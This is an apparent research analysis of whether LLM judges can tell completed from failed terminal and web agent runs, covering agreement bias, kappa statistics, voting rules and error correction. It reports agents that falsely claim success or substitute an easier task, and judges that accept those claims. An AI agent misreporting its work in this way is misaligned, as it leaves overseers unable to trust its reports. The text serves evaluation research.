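The plausible share of completed runs among the failures ranges from about a fifth to four fifths. The judges' figure is consistent with this range, though near the top, but the range is so wide that this gives the figure little support.

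Terminal-World's tests also differ from those in the other studies. Gemini-3-Flash worked from written evaluation criteria with exact file names and values, so it did not have to guess the right answer. These criteria should prevent some errors, although they can also introduce requirements that the instruction leaves out. In the astrophysics task, the last step of the agent's guideline is to check for 1,280 entries and for the value 271828 under the right key, which are the figures in the tests. When the guideline includes the tests' requirements like this, an agent should rarely finish the task and fail because of an unstated requirement, which makes a rejection rate of one half harder to believe.

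Terminal-World's tests received high ratings, averaging 2.92 out of 3. But if GLM-5's own verdicts on the failed runs are right, the tests it gave full marks rejected 49% of all completed runs.

The ratings are weak evidence, however, because the scoring instructions reward "specific" assertions, and the test in the archiving task was flawed because it was too specific. The raters could read the tests and explore the environment, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask them to try a correct solution. GLM-5's two judgments may conflict less than they seem to, since it was given a strict test in one exercise and a competent-looking transcript in the other, and never had to compare them.

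Cheng and colleagues could narrow the range without judges by having people write correct solutions to a random sample of tasks, working from the instructions alone, and counting how many the verifiers accept. An acceptance rate near 50% would make the judges' figure credible, while a rate of 85% or more would mean that most of the 203 runs the judges called completed had actually failed.

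## How well a judge can tell completion from a transcript

The 67.7% in Terminal-World counts runs that most judges called completed, and "completed" can mean three different things. A run may pass the tests, which the verifier settles. It may satisfy the instruction, which a person can usually settle by opening the final files. Or it may only read as if it satisfied the instruction. The four failed versions of the revenue task separate these meanings:

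| Version | Passes the tests? | Satisfies the instruction? | Reads as if completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the test looks for an unstated key | No | Yes | Yes |
| B: the date filter drops one day | No | No | Yes, unless the reader spots one wrong comparison |
| C: the agent adds up list prices | No | No | Yes, unless the reader checks the choice of column |
| D: the agent copies the sample | No | No | Only in its final message |

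Cheng and colleagues asked their judges whether the agent had completed the task, which is the second meaning. But a judge that sees only the instruction and the transcript must infer this from how the run reads, and it can mistake a success for a failure or a failure for a success. For example, an agent may write a correct file and then get stuck in a text editor until time runs out, so a successful run looks like a failure.

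### What a transcript leaves out

A judge can't directly see the contents of a file that the agent never printed. For example, in the astrophysics task, an agent could save all 1,280 memory values to a file and print only "done".

Printed output can also be incomplete. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents use both a desktop and a command line and receive a shortened version of each command's output. A judge reading the shortened output could miss an error message that was cut.

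Terminal-World's transcripts may contain more evidence than most. The prompt that generates the agent's guideline requires every step to include a way to confirm that it worked, such as checking that a generated file is in the right folder. An agent that follows the guideline will often print what it has made. But a check is only useful if it can expose the error, and a judge may count the comparison of totals in version B in the agent's favor even though that comparison could not have revealed the missing day.

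Missing evidence can make a judge less generous to the agent. The models in Dong and colleagues' audit accepted more failure labels when they did not have the screenshots, but they knew that each run had a failing score. A judge asked only whether the agent finished may instead rely on the agent's own account, which could make it more generous.

### Failed runs that end in a confident claim

An agent's account of its run can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues found four types of failure in their own model's runs. In the examples they give, two of these types end in a timeout, and a judge should find those runs easy to reject because the agent never says it has finished. The other two types end with the agent falsely claiming success.

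They call one of these **premature completion**, and their example is the run with the forbidden synonyms. The agent correctly reported that no layout warnings remained, which the terminal output confirmed, but it also falsely claimed that the replacements came from the list. To catch the false claim, a judge would need a transcript containing both the replacements and the synonym list, and would have to check each replacement against the list.

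The other type is **task substitution**, as in the run that submitted the label "Embossed text" when the correct answer was a string beginning with "flag". A judge can reject this run without knowing the answer, because the agent never decoded the movements the task was about. But a judge that checks only for a plausible result and a confident ending has no grounds to reject it.

Cheng and colleagues do not report testing the four judges on these runs. Doing so would have been useful because people had already established what was wrong with each run.

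### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models that can read images spot failed runs. They used about 1,300 website and desktop runs from VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The agents succeeded in 47% of the VisualWebArena runs and 22% of the OSWorld runs. Each judge saw the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, then labeled the run a success, partial success or failure. The researchers counted partial success as failure.

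A judge's sensitivity is the share of completed runs that it calls completed, and its specificity is the share of uncompleted runs that it calls uncompleted. Almost all the judges had high sensitivity and much lower specificity. Andrade and colleagues use the term "agreement bias" for this tendency to approve flawed work. They summarize failure detection rates as going as low as 50%, but their weakest judge detected only 34% of failures.

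| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity with the two-step method | Specificity with the two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The proposed remedy is a two-step method. First, the judge sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run should involve. Then it reads the run and judges it using that description. Writing the description first gives the judge a standard that the agent's behavior has not influenced. Across the models, the method raised specificity by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14.

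The better verdicts also helped agents that received them while working. On VisualWebArena, feedback from an ordinary judge raised an agent's success rate from 45% to 46%, while feedback from a two-step judge raised it to 54%. An ordinary judge approves many runs that need correcting, so it often gives the agent no reason to change its approach.

The method makes judges stricter, and they sometimes reject runs that the benchmark accepts. For example, an agent told to buy the cheapest product of a certain type may search for it and buy the first result. If that happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's script passes the run, but a two-step judge may reject it because the agent never compared prices. Whether the judge is wrong is debatable, since it depends on whether a lucky guess counts as completing the task.

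Errors in the reference labels could explain some of the apparent agreement bias, but they cannot be its main cause. Andrade and colleagues treated the benchmarks' own scripts as correct, and scripts can reject finished work, as the previous section showed. A judge that correctly accepted such work would look biased. But they repaired the VisualWebArena scripts, and the repaired versions agreed almost perfectly with human labels on an outside set of runs. The bias was still worse on VisualWebArena than on OSWorld.

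GPT-4.1 is also one of the four Terminal-World judges. With a specificity of 64%, it would call 36% of runs completed even if the agent had completed none. It accepted 66.0% of Terminal-World's failed runs. For judge error alone to explain that figure, its error rate on those runs would have to be nearly twice the 36%.

It could well be higher than 36%. Andrade and colleagues found that the bias grew when the agent was stronger relative to the judge, and Terminal-World's runs came from a capable model following a guideline. They also found that asking a plain yes-or-no question made the bias worse. In one comparison on VisualWebArena, it cut failure detection from 47% to 36%. Their judges did not read the agent's messages, whereas a complete Terminal-World transcript includes the agent's analysis and plan at every step. It could also be lower, because many of the errors that remained after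 the two-step method came from misread images, and terminal runs are mostly text.

### Judges and rules against expert labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compares language-model judges and rule-based checks with human verdicts. It covers 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks. Six experts on web agents used the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning to label whether each run succeeded, and could open the environment when the screenshots were not enough. A second annotator relabeled one group of runs and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

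Lù and colleagues report precision and recall. Precision is the share of runs a judge calls successful that the experts also called successful. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of runs the experts called successful that the judge also calls successful.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
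| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The rules rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one, a user asked for the nearest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the rule rejected it because it required exactly "Acadia National Park". This is good evidence for Cheng and colleagues' argument about verifiers. Terminal-World's tests would have to reject about half of all completed runs for the judges' figure to be right, and the human-written rules in these web benchmarks came close to that rate.

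None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. Experts labeled about three in ten of the runs that GPT-4o approved as failures. Compared with the experts, the rules usually passed too few runs and the judges too many. On WebArena, the rules passed an average of 26% of runs across the four agents, the experts 38% and GPT-4o 49%.

These figures suggest that roughly a quarter of the WebArena runs that the rules failed were really successes. Of the runs that the rules passed, 79% were correct, so the rules identified successes in about 21% of all runs and missed them in another 18%. The estimate is close to the 5 in 23 that Dong and colleagues found in their WebArena sample, and far below the two thirds in Terminal-World. The agents are different and weaker, which lowers the share, but the comparison shows that most of the runs a verifier fails can be real failures even when it is very strict.

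Lù and colleagues also examined why GPT-4o approved failed runs, and found that it often relied on the agent's account of what it had done. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then stated that it had applied the filter. GPT-4o repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the run successful. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, said so, and stopped, but GPT-4o wrote that the agent had purchased it.

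The cereal run is the web equivalent of premature completion. The agent's message was accurate, and a reader who compared it with the word "buy" would have noticed the missing step. So a judge can approve an unfinished run even when the transcript contains everything needed to reject it.

Giving the judge more evidence did not reliably improve its precision. With GPT-4o Mini as judge, precision was 60.7% without any view of the final page and 64.5% with a screenshot. Adding a text description of the page's elements to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%.

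### Faults planted in correct runs

Expert labels are expensive and sometimes disputed. Mohammadi avoided needing them by planting faults in correct runs. The correct runs come from a simulated customer-support desk, where a script handles refund requests without error. A program changes one step of a run and replays the rest, so that the environment produces the observations that follow. Of the 400 resulting runs, 100 are clean and 300 contain one fault each, with 50 runs for each of six fault types.

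Each faulty run came from a correct run, called its clean parent. **Paired discrimination** is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. The score is +1 if the judge flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags both equally often, however many faults it appears to catch.

Mohammadi first tested a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility or refunding the wrong amount. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs they were made from at the same rates because the replies were identical. On full-price refunds, it flagged 13 of 17 correct runs. Its paired discrimination was zero on all four types.

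The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the 100 clean runs. Both seeing the steps and being told to check them mattered. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69.

The step-checking judge did much worse on faults in the reply itself. One fault type adds an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. The judge flagged only 9 of these 50 runs, and eight of the nine contained the same sentence about a voucher. It caught only 1 of the 42 runs that contained one of the other three invented sentences. In one run, the agent claimed in its reply to have canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and declared the run clean with a confidence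 of 0.92.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 requests, and a rule checker found faults in 13 of the runs, all 13 of which had ended too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that made the request sound resolved. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, and the same model was both agent and judge. But this kind of failure, in which the agent stops early and presents the work as done, matters most for Terminal-World.

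The paired method would apply directly to Terminal-World. In the revenue example, a judge could read version B alongside a run that differs only in having the correct date filter. If the judge accepts both, its acceptance of B is no evidence that the totals are right. Cheng and colleagues report no verdicts on passing runs, so no one can make even a rough version of this comparison for their judges.

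### What better judges do differently

Some judges perform much better than these. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one that they call the Universal Verifier. It is a language-model judge for web tasks, not an execution verifier. Its procedure has several stages:

1. From the task alone, it writes a list of separate criteria for success.
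2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's claims where they conflict.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. It decides separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got what they asked for.

This method, like Andrade and colleagues', makes the judge commit to a standard before it sees the run. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote the criteria and scored them in one pass, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They attribute about half of their improvement in agreement with human labels to better criteria.

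The paper compares its judge with two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of human-labeled runs. The table includes Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two raters.

| Judge | Failures accepted, 140 runs | Successes rejected, 140 runs | Cohen's kappa, 140 runs | Failures accepted, 106 runs | Successes rejected, 106 runs | Cohen's kappa, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
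| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

On the 106 runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, so a language-model judge can avoid agreement bias. If Terminal-World's judges behaved like this one, 67.7% would probably be an underestimate, because the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of successful runs and accepts very few failures.

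Rosset and colleagues credit their judge's design more than its underlying model, GPT-5.2. When they put GPT-5.2 into the two older judges, kappa improved only modestly on some comparisons and fell for WebJudge on the 140 runs. On those same runs, the switch to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures that WebVoyager accepted from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. A newer model may therefore accept far fewer runs without being much more accurate.

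Human annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure because it pointed to a problem they had missed. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs marked successful in Lù and colleagues' collection and considered eight of them failures by their own standard. Judges and people disagree partly because they differ in how strictly they read the task.

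### Letting the judge inspect the result

Another way to improve a judge is to let it inspect what the agent produced. *AJ-Bench* tests this with 516 runs on 155 tasks. For tasks with files, databases and office documents, it replays the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state of the environment, so the judge can open files or query the database before giving a verdict. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

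With this access, GPT-5-mini's average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were smaller on the tasks most like terminal work:

| Type of task | GPT-5-mini, transcript only | GPT-5-mini, with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, transcript only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and folders | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
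| Presentation slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |

One likely reason is that commands and their results are text, so command-line transcripts already contain much of the evidence. A transcript of mouse clicks shows much less about how a slide ended up. Terminal-World's judges therefore lost less by reading transcripts than judges of desktop work would have.

Even so, the transcript-only F1 scores of 60 to 66 on file and database tasks are no better than a judge would get by accepting every run. *AJ-Bench* aimed for a balance of successes and failures on these tasks, and accepting every run in an evenly split set gives an F1 of about 67. F1 does not show whether a judge is too generous or too strict, so these scores are evidence of poor judging but not of agreement bias.

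A stronger model can partly make up for lacking tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 from transcripts alone, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. It scored 75.7 on files and 73.2 on databases. Terminal-World used a smaller model from the same generation, Gemini-3-Flash, which *AJ-Bench* did not test as a transcript-only judge.

CUA-Universe also relies on a judge, GPT-5.4, that works from the record of a run. The judge scores each run from 0 to 1, and Shi and colleagues keep those scoring at least 0.75 for training.

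The training results are favorable but indirect evidence of the judge's accuracy. A small model trained on the runs the judge accepted improved from 24.6% to 40.2% on OSWorld, where official scripts did the scoring. This suggests that the accepted runs were useful, but Cheng and colleagues found that failed runs can be useful training data too, so the improvement does not show that the judge sorted them correctly. The trained model's score on CUA-Universe's own benchmark also rose, from 0.189 to 0.582, but GPT-5.4 did the scoring there too, so that gain is not an independent check.

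### Which conditions the 300-run experiment met

The accurate judges in these studies had advantages that the inaccurate ones lacked. Cheng and colleagues gave their judges some of them:

| Condition | In the 300-run experiment |
|---|---|
| The judge sees every step, not only the final reply | Met |
| The judge must check each step or requirement | Not reported |
| The judge sets out what success requires before reading the run | Not reported |
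| The judge can inspect the final files | Not met |
| The judge can answer "partly completed" | Not reported; the results give only a completion rate |
| People have checked the judge's verdicts on similar runs | Not met |

Their judges could see faults that don't change the final message, but Mohammadi's judge could not because it saw only the reply.

Cheng and colleagues could have let the four judges inspect the final files, as they let a different set of judges explore the environments when rating the quality of the tasks. Their transcripts record the commands that the agent ran, so they could still restore the final state by replaying those commands, as *AJ-Bench* did, and ask the same four judges again. Inspecting the files would help most with runs like the astrophysics task, where the answer is in a file that the agent may never have printed.

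It would help less with a run like the synonym task, where the judge must remember a restriction and test the agent's claim against it. The judge's instructions matter more there. A judge told to list every requirement and find evidence for each would have to look for the synonym list, while one asked only whether the task was done could stop at the warning count of zero. Because the prompt is unpublished, it is possible that the transcripts held enough evidence to reject many of the 203 runs but the judges were never told to look for it.

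## What Fleiss' kappa measures

Cheng and colleagues call their judges' Fleiss' kappa of 0.742 substantial and take it as evidence that the high completion rate does not depend on any one judge. Kappa supports that conclusion, but it measures only how much the judges agree with one another, and all four could agree on a wrong answer.

### How to calculate it

Kappa began as a statistic for two raters, and Fleiss (1971), in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended it to any fixed number of raters per item. For yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation has four steps:

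1. For each item i, find Pᵢ, the share of pairs of raters who agree.
2. Average Pᵢ over all the items to get the observed agreement, P̄.
3. Find the chance agreement, Pₑ. This is how often two raters would agree if they voted at random but said "completed" as often as the whole panel does. If p is the share of "completed" votes, Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)².
4. Calculate κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Kappa is negative if the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

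Four judges form six pairs. If all four agree, Pᵢ is 1. In a 3–1 split, the three pairs within the majority agree, so Pᵢ is 1/2. In a 2–2 split, two pairs agree, so Pᵢ is 1/3.

For example, suppose four judges read the four failed versions of the revenue run and a fifth run, E, in which the agent gets stuck in a text editor until time runs out and never writes a total. The votes are invented:

| Run | "Completed" votes | "Not completed" votes | Agreeing pairs | Did the agent complete the task? |
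|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the test looks for an unstated key | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| B: the date filter drops one day | 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | No |
| C: the agent adds up list prices | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | No |
| D: the agent copies the sample | 2 | 2 | 2 of 6 | No |
| E: the agent runs out of time | 0 | 4 | 6 of 6 | No |

In total, 23 of the 30 pairs agree, so P̄ is 0.767. The judges cast 13 of their 20 votes for "completed", so p is 0.65 and Pₑ is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. Kappa is therefore (0.767 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.49.

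The calculation doesn't use the last column. Version B counts as full agreement even though all four judges missed the faulty date filter. In version C, the one judge who noticed the wrong column lowers kappa. If that judge had missed the error too, kappa would rise to 0.68.

### What 0.742 implies about the 300 runs

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many runs divided their judges, but P̄ can be calculated from kappa and Pₑ. Across the four judges, 67.1% of the votes were "completed", so Pₑ is 0.671² + 0.329² = 0.558. With a kappa of 0.742, P̄ is 0.558 + 0.742 × 0.442 = 0.886. Two judges chosen at random would therefore agree on about 89% of the runs.

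The number of unanimous verdicts depends on how the judges split on the other runs. If they split 3–1 on every disputed run, they were unanimous on about 77% of the runs (232 of 300). If they split 2–2 on nearly all of the disputed runs, they were unanimous on about 83% (248 of 300). Judges who voted "completed" at random 67.1% of the time would have been unanimous on only 21%.

The split must also produce the published 203 majority verdicts, along with 805 "completed" votes and a kappa of 0.742. Regardless of how Cheng and colleagues resolved ties, this is possible only if the four judges unanimously accepted between 160 and 180 runs. So every judge accepted more than half of the sample.

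The judges also largely agreed on which runs to reject. If one judge accepted a run, the chance that another did too was about 92%, and for rejections it was about 83%. They were clearly all responding to something in the transcripts, which could have been whether the agent completed the task or only whether it sounded as if it had.

### Where the word "substantial" comes from

The label comes from a scale by Landis and Koch (1977), on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and 0.81 to 1.00 is almost perfect. Cheng and colleagues likewise call their kappas of 0.873 and 0.881 on the table questions "near-perfect".

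These boundaries are conventions. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for placing them where they did, and a later version by Altman uses "good" where they use "substantial". *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* notes that how much agreement is enough depends on the purpose. A kappa of 0.742 may be adequate for estimating an average over 300 runs, but it is less reassuring for a developer deciding which individual runs to penalize, because the judges disagreed on roughly a fifth of the runs.

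### How the mix of runs changes kappa

Kappa depends on the runs as well as on the judges. Leaving run E out of the worked example doesn't change the judges' votes on the other four runs, but it lowers kappa from 0.49 to 0.04. Observed agreement drops only from 77% to 71%. But 81% of the remaining votes are "completed", so chance agreement rises from 55% to 70%, almost as high as observed agreement.

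Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) treat as a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*. Suppose two judges chosen at random from a panel of four agree on 92% of runs. If half of the votes are "completed", kappa is 0.84. If 95% are "completed", the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, and kappa is only about 0.16.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme example. Two raters classify 125 people by whether they have a trait. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Their agreement is 94.4%, but the coefficient is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

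The same effect appears among LLM judges. In *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, five models marked each of 9,808 requirements as met or not met. They were unanimous on 86.3% of the requirements, more often than Terminal-World's four judges, yet their kappa was only 0.573. These figures imply that about 92% of their verdicts fell into one category. If the verdicts had been split evenly between met and not met, the same level of agreement would have given a kappa of 0.87.

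A low kappa in such cases is more than a flaw in the formula, and it matters to someone looking for failures. In the example with 95% "completed" votes, if one judge rejects a run, another has only a 20% chance of rejecting it too. The judges agree often because they accept nearly every run, and they have shown little ability to agree on which runs failed.

In Terminal-World, the imbalance has only a small effect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* models two raters and finds that the paradox begins to appear when more than 60% of cases have the trait. The judges' 67% is only slightly above that. With evenly balanced votes, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.77 instead of 0.742.

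The mix of easy and hard runs could matter more. A run that times out in the middle of a command is easy to reject, and a sample with many such runs would produce a high kappa even if the judges often disagreed about the rest. Cheng and colleagues could check this by calculating kappa separately for runs where the agent declared the task complete.

### What Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha change

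Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement when most votes fall into one category. In Gwet's account, raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and they guess on only some items. The alternative coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement in two parts:

- If at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half of the time.
- The probability that at least one of them guesses is roughly 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when the votes are evenly balanced and falls towards 0 as they become one-sided.

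Multiplying the two gives a chance agreement of 2p(1 − p). As votes become more one-sided, chance agreement therefore falls in AC1 but rises in kappa. The table shows this effect. All its coefficients except the published kappas are calculated from the figures above.

| Case | Pairwise agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented panel, 50% of votes "completed" | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Invented panel, 95% of votes "completed" | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
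| Gwet's two raters | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| *OmniaBench* | 94% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Terminal-World | 89% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Judges who say "completed" at random 95% of the time | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

AC1's main weakness for this purpose, shown in the last row, is that judges who approve 95% of runs without reading them would get an AC1 of 0.90. The score is this high because the formula treats one-sided votes as evidence that raters rarely guess, which is a poor assumption for language models with agreement bias. Gwet's model also assumes that any rating that is not a guess is correct, but a judge that believes an agent's false claim is wrong without guessing.

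The AC1 of 0.80 does not make the Terminal-World result more convincing than 0.742 does, because the two numbers are on different scales. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1.

Krippendorff's alpha gives nearly the same value as Fleiss' kappa here. It allows for missing ratings and includes a small-sample correction. When every judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every run, alpha equals κ + (1 − κ)/V, where V is the total number of votes. In the worked example, which has 20 votes, kappa is 0.49 and alpha is 0.51. For Terminal-World's 1,200 votes, both are 0.742.

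Alpha would be more useful if the judges could also answer "partly completed", because a weighted version can treat "completed" against "partly completed" as a smaller disagreement than "completed" against "not completed". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, suggest that weighted coefficients suit many labeling tasks better than kappa, although their values are even harder to interpret.

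### Perfect agreement on wrong verdicts

All of these coefficients measure reliability (whether raters give the same answer), not validity (whether the answer is right). Suppose four judges all accept a run if the agent confidently says it has finished, and reject it otherwise. In the worked example, they would accept versions A to D and reject E. They would agree on every run, so kappa would be 1, but they would report a completion rate of 80% when the agent had completed only one task in five.

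Four careful judges who opened the output files would accept only version A. Their kappa would also be 1, so a reader could not use kappa to tell the careful panel from the credulous one.

The level of agreement limits how accurate the judges can be on average, because when two judges disagree about a run, one of them must be wrong. For Terminal-World, the splits imply that at least 69 of the 1,200 verdicts were wrong, so the judges' average accuracy was at most about 94%. But the level of agreement doesn't set a useful minimum. If all the unanimous verdicts were wrong, along with the majority verdict in every 3–1 split, average accuracy could be as low as 6% with the same kappa.

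The result looks much stronger if the judges make their mistakes independently. Gwet shows that two such judges, each correct with probability a whether or not the trait is present, agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this equal to 0.886 gives an accuracy of 94% or 6%. If the judges are better than chance, their accuracy is 94% and the agent completed about 69% of the tasks, so Cheng and colleagues' figure would be nearly right.

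But the four judges are likely to share some mistakes, because they all read the same transcripts, with the same gaps and closing claims from the agent. Shen and colleagues also warn that agreement among their own five judges does not show that the verdicts are correct or rule out a bias that several models share.

Agreement is still good evidence that the result does not come from one unusual judge. Gemini-3-Flash accepted the most runs, but the other three judges accepted nearly as many, so its higher acceptance rate cannot explain the result.

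Cheng and colleagues could also test for one likely shared error without new human labels, by comparing the judges' verdicts with the flag the agent sets when it declares a task complete. If the judges accepted nearly every run with the flag and rejected nearly every run without it, their high kappa might reflect only that they all relied on the agent's declaration. If they rejected many flagged runs, they must have used other evidence.

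### Human raters and unanimous labels

Human raters can agree much less than these four models, even on simpler questions. In *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025), agents solved school-level math problems by dividing them into small subtasks, such as adding a list of numbers. Three crowdworkers judged whether the agent had succeeded at each subtask, given its role, its input and a set of criteria. All the workers had passed a qualification test, but their kappa was 0.41.

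Landis and Koch would call that moderate. Sung and colleagues considered it too low for training a model to detect failures, and kept only the 973 subtasks, out of 1,975, on which all three workers agreed. (These counts do not quite fit the reported kappa. If the labels were yes-or-no, unanimity on 973 of 1,975 subtasks would allow a kappa of at most about 0.32, so the two figures may come from different calculations or different subsets of the data.)

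Terminal-World's higher kappa does not mean that its judges were more accurate than the crowdworkers. A false message that misleads all the models raises kappa because they make the same mistake, while people who lose concentration at different moments lower it by making different mistakes. Human agreement also varies widely with the raters and the question, and reached 0.929 among Hu and colleagues' annotators.

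Keeping only unanimous verdicts would barely change the Terminal-World result. It would leave 232 to 248 runs, of which the judges accepted between 67% and 75%, so disputed runs don't explain the high completion rate. But this filter removes only errors the judges disagree about. In the worked example, it would discard versions C and D but keep version B, which is missing a day of sales, as a completed run.

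## What a majority vote and its interval can support

The majority-vote figure of 67.7% has a confidence interval of 62.2% to 72.8%, which accounts only for chance in which 300 runs were sampled. It doesn't account for the judges' mistakes, which could shift the figure by much more.

### Calculating the interval

The majority accepted 203 of 300 runs, a proportion p of 0.6767. Cheng and colleagues do not name their method, but the Wilson interval gives almost the same result. With n = 300 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the calculation is:

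- **Center:** (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.6831 / 1.0128 = 0.674
- **Half-width:** z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.0533 / 1.0128 = 0.053

The interval therefore runs from 0.622 to 0.727.

The interval means that if the same judges had read all of the roughly 3,400 failed runs, their majority would probably have accepted between 62% and 73% of them. Reading them all would remove this uncertainty, but it would not make the judges more accurate.

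### How ties affect the rate

The rule for counting two-to-two ties is unreported and could have changed the majority figure, but the published rates and kappa limit how many ties there could have been. There were between 1 and 16 if every tie counted as "not completed", and between 1 and 22 if every tie counted as "completed".

The same figures put bounds on how many runs would pass under other voting rules. The ranges below assume that Cheng and colleagues treated all ties alike.

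| "Completed" votes required | Runs accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 160–180 | 53–60% |
| At least three | 181–203 | 60–68% |
| At least two | 203–219 | 68–73% |
| At least one | 223–241 | 74–80% |

Depending on how ties are counted, the pass rate could be anywhere from 60.3% to 73.0%, a wider range than the confidence interval. The finding that the judges accepted most of the runs holds under every tie rule.

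A majority figure also doesn't show how close each vote was. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a majority is right, assuming the advisers vote independently and each is right with probability a. If the majority leads by d votes, that probability is 1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)^d). For judges who are right 70% of the time, a 4–0 vote is right 97% of the time and a 3–1 vote 84%. A tie broken by a coin toss is right half the time. Publishing the number of runs with each split would show how many of the 203 verdicts were close.

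The best voting rule depends on the mistakes the judges make. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most of the models recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When the panel instead rejected feedback that at least four judges called invalid, it caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

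Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number of vetoes. Without labels, Cheng and colleagues could have made their rule stricter, but they could not have known whether that made it more accurate.

### Correcting for the judges' errors

Suppose that a share θ of the 300 runs really were completed. The judges accept some of these correctly and some of the others by mistake, so the rate they report is:

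observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judges' measured error rates. The table below applies the formula and the interval to the majority figure of 67.7%. The sensitivity of 0.95 and the four specificities are illustrative, because no one has measured the judges' sensitivity or specificity on these 300 runs. The intervals omit a small-sample adjustment and assume that people have also labeled 50 completed and 50 uncompleted runs to measure the judges' errors.

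| Specificity | Corrected completion rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 68% | 59–76% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 45–71% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 17–62% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 0–56% |

If the judges' specificity is 0.7, for example, the agent completed about 174 of the 300 runs. The judges accepted 165 of those and 38 of the other 126, for a total of 203.

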